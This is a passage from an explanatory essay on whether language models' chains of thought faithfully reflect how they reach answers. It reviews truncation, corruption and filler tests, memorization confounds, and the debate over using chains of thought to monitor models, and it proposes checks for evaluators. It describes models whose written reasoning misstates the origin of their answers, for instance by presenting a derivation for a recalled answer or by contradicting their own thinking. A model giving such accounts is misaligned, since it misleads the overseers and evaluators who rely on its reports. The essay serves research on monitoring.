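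In the *truncation* test, they cut each chain after every sentence and asked the model for an answer, as later researchers did in forced answering. The score is roughly how often these early answers differed from the final one, averaged over the cuts. It was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles. On LogiQA, a logic test, the score was 0.26, but writing a chain of thought raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, so the text often changed the model's answers without making them much better.

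In the *corruption* test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. The scores were 0.52 for AQuA and 0.07 for ARC Easy. In the *filler* test, rows of dots replaced the whole chain. The dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight sets, so the extra forward passes alone did not help.

Item recall distorts all three tests. A model that has stored the answer gives it wherever researchers cut off the chain of thought, so its truncation score is zero. This correctly shows that the model didn't need the chain. But a model that truthfully writes "I remember this problem" also scores zero, and so does one that could recall the answer but works it out when it has room to write. Lanham and colleagues accept that a chain can be faithful even if the answer was determined before the model wrote the chain.

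Corruption tests are ambiguous in a different way. Suppose a model is working out how many pages James writes in a year, and researchers change "12 pages a week" to "15 pages a week" in its chain of thought. A model that calculates from this text will answer 15 × 52 = 780. If it answers 624, it may have recalled that number, corrected the mistake, or reproduced the next line of a stored solution, "12 × 52 = 624". In the last case, the model may have needed the earlier text to retrieve that line, but the test would suggest that its answer didn't depend on the text.

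The filler test works only if the model has room to improve. Lanham and colleagues' model got 96% of ARC Easy right with no chain of thought, so filler dots could hardly have raised its score. If it recalled most of those answers, the test is weak evidence of whether it would use extra passes on problems it had to compute.

Many chains also end with a line such as "The answer is 624." *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested chains with correct steps and a wrong last line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer from that line 63% to 100% of the time, while Qwen 2.5-32B did so about 1% of the time. A small model can therefore seem to depend on its reasoning when it is only copying the last line. A model that recalls 624, writes it at the end of its chain and copies it into its answer would also seem to depend on its reasoning.

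To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a rough measure of unfaithfulness: how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The 175-billion-weight model did so more often than the 13-billion-weight model on seven of the eight sets, and they concluded that larger models tend to be less faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated this with other families of models and corrected for the models' tendency to favour certain answer letters. The corrected measure of unfaithfulness had a strong positive correlation with accuracy (R² = 0.74).

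Some of this follows from arithmetic. If a model gets 95% of four-option questions right both with and without a chain of thought, the two answers must agree at least 90% of the time, however faithful the chains are. If it gets 50% right both ways and its errors are random, they agree only about a third of the time. Bentham and colleagues also suggest that capable models may have stored the content of the steps in their weights, which would make them look unfaithful because they could answer correctly without writing the steps out.

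### Right answers after wrong steps

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a corruption test and then checked whether memorized answers could explain the result. For each GSM8K problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a chain of thought that ended in an arithmetic mistake, and a reasoning model continued from there. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. The planted text said that 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs used the 6 and ended its chain of thought at $20, but gave $18 as its final answer.

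Recoveries like this were very rare when nobody had planted a mistake, at most 1.9% of cases. With planted mistakes they were common, and one explanation is that the models had memorized the answers to a famous test. GPT-5 therefore rewrote the problems with new names, settings and numbers. In the new version of the ducks problem, Carlos picks 30 oranges, keeps 6, uses 8 for juice and sells the rest for $1 each, making $16. The table gives the share of problems on which each model reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking but then answered correctly:

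| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% |
| R1-trained, 8B | 55.1% | 68.5% |
| R1-trained, 14B | 77.4% | 71.2% |
| R1-trained, 32B | 74.0% | 71.6% |

Phan and colleagues conclude that memorized answers do not explain the recoveries. The rewritten problems do show that models can recover without a stored answer. Reciting the old solution would not have helped, because it leads to 18 instead of 16. The models may still have used a practised template, since the rewriting kept the order of the steps. But a model could have recalled some answers to the original problems and computed the answers to the rewritten ones. The two sets of problems may also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had instructions to keep the new solutions easy to follow, which may be why the two smallest models recovered more often on the rewritten problems.

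Phan and colleagues think the models have a hidden ability to detect mistakes. A simpler possibility is that a model solves the problem again while writing its final answer. In the ducks problem, the 32-billion-weight model's final answer included the correct steps 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. To rule out this possibility, the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted thinking, and the model still recovered 66.8% of the time. But in their example, the corrupted thinking contained every number the model needed to solve the problem again.

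In another variant, they forced the final answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above". The same model recovered 62.6% of the time, and in those cases its answer contradicted the thinking it was supposedly based on. The chain of thought was a poor account of where the answer came from even on problems that the model probably computed, so unfaithful text is not a reliable sign of recall.

### Text that helps a model remember

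A model may also need its chain of thought to recall an answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. All three did better with reasoning, even though most of the questions needed only a single fact and left little to work out.

Researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of 1,000 questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model must have been using the extra forward passes. In a separate comparison, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, which suggests that the repeated phrase gave most of the gain from reasoning on a single try. But over as many as 100 tries, no amount of filler matched real reasoning, and on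 the first set, adding filler stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens.

Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots, but their model had not been specially trained to reason, and their questions were different. A model trained to write long chains of thought may have learned to use the extra passes whatever the text contains.

The content of the chain helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning but got the right one when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such chains, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with its reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. In the Nepal example, the model named the tenth king correctly when given the earlier ones, but named the seventh when given filler.

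They compare this with a theory of human memory in which thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. The process can also go wrong when a model recalls false facts on the way. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts in the chain were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions explain some of this gap, since they lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but the researchers still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared chains written for the same question.

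The list of kings helped produce the answer, and it partly describes how the model found it. A truncation test would correctly show that the model relied on the list, but an evaluator would be wrong to infer that the model had computed the answer. By contrast, "Let me think." can help a model reach an answer without describing how.

### Should anyone read these tokens as thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that users should not treat a model's chain of thought as a record of thinking. But *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model.

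Their best evidence comes from models trained on text that could not have explained the answers, as in the maze experiments with mismatched search records. In another experiment, they varied the share of mismatched records in the training data. Accuracy was high when all the records were correct and when all were mismatched, and fell only when the two were mixed. They suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern to learn from, whether or not the pattern makes sense. In question answering, language models also did better after training on incorrect steps with correct answers than after training on correct steps.

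They also found that when users could not check an answer themselves, seeing the chain of thought or a summary of it made them more likely to accept the answer, even if it was wrong.

These experiments show that a chain of thought can help a model without being a true account of how it reached its answer, and that people trust the text too readily. They leave open whether it is ever a true account, especially in large reasoning models, which also learn from rewards for correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues expect such rewards to make the text less meaningful, because the rewards depend only on the answer. But some of the text seems to match what happens inside the model, since probes showed that DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered more often when it was less sure of its answer.

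A more moderate view is that chains of thought are imperfect but informative. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes this view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The paper compares chains of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that take planning or a lot of memory. Its experiments suggest that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model.

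A LessWrong commenter defends a similar view in response to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which found that models often used a hint in the question without mentioning it. The commenter argues that a model can use a hint within a single forward pass, whereas a complicated plan would need many sequential steps, which the model would have to write down.

Recall is a weak point for this view, because a model can retrieve the answer to even a very hard problem without using its scratchpad. If a model fails to mention that it remembered the answer 385, the omission matters little to someone reading the scratchpad for dangerous plans, but it would badly mislead someone measuring the model's mathematical ability.

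Others argue that faithfulness depends on whether the model needs the text for the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which faithfulness depended jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the chain. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Jia and Mu took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, planted a mistake in one step of its chain of thought, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two people who checked a random sample put the BIG-Bench Hard figure at 24%, still above the other two.

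On long arithmetic expressions, changing a number misled the model 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Asserting a wrong answer to the same kind of expression misled it only 18.6% of the time, so the result also depends on whether the model is using what the planted mistake affects.

Jia and Mu attribute the pattern to difficulty, but they didn't check which answers the model had memorized. GSM8K is easy and widely copied, while long random expressions are hard and unlikely to be stored, so recall could explain part of the difference. They acknowledge that difficulty may correlate with how often material appears in training data. Among MMLU subjects, planted mistakes had the least effect on high-school psychology (7.5%) and the most on global facts (53.7%). Questions about global facts mostly call for recall, so the chain of thought may matter most where a model's memory is weak.

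The pattern was also less regular in a 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. That model was misled in only 2.7% of cases on MMLU and 5.1% on GSM8K, even though it was less accurate on GSM8K. None of the models had more than 9 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for much larger ones. Jia and Mu also stress that they measured whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's computation. A model that ignores a planted mistake may still have described its computation accurately in the original text.

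### How people's accounts compare

People's explanations have similar faults. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) notes that people may leave out important causes, misdescribe how they reasoned, or try to persuade instead of explaining. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* questions why anyone would expect language models to explain themselves better. It adds that experiments where the written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer rule out only the naive view that the question affects the answer solely through that reasoning.

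The students in Rickard's and Anderson's experiments reported their strategies after answering, but a chain of thought comes before the final answer and can affect it, much like working on paper. A student who multiplies 4,317 by 286 on paper needs the partial products to reach the total, but one who has already seen the answer key can write the same lines just to satisfy a teacher.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users their models' chains of thought, and that users may see a summary instead. Because the summary is a description of the reasoning written afterwards, it could be misleading even if the hidden chain of thought was faithful.

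### What to establish about recall before scoring

An evaluator should first ask the model the question several times without a chain of thought. If the model usually answers correctly, the evaluator can change a number and ask again, still without a chain of thought, to help distinguish recall from silent computation. If the model fails without a chain of thought, it may still rely on recall when it writes one, because it may need to write out related facts or a stored solution before it can reach the answer.

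The evaluator should then let the model write a full chain of thought for the changed problem. Steps that keep the original problem's numbers suggest that the model is reciting a solution. Truncation and corruption tests are also easier to interpret on changed problems, since the model is unlikely to have memorized their answers. Before corrupting the steps, the evaluator should remove any line that states the final answer, because otherwise the test may only measure whether the model copies it.

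With this evidence, the evaluator can compare what the text implies about the answer's origin with where the answer probably came from. If the model recalled 385, the text is faithful when the model wrote that it remembered the problem and unfaithful when it presented a derivation, even if every step is valid and a truncation test shows that the answer depends on the derivation. If the model recited a solution, the evaluator should record separately that the steps produced the answer and that the model did not work them out.

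The evaluator should leave the original chain of thought unscored if the evidence doesn't show whether the model recalled the original answer. A faithful chain of thought for the changed problem doesn't show this, because the model may have computed the answer to the changed problem but recalled the answer to the original.
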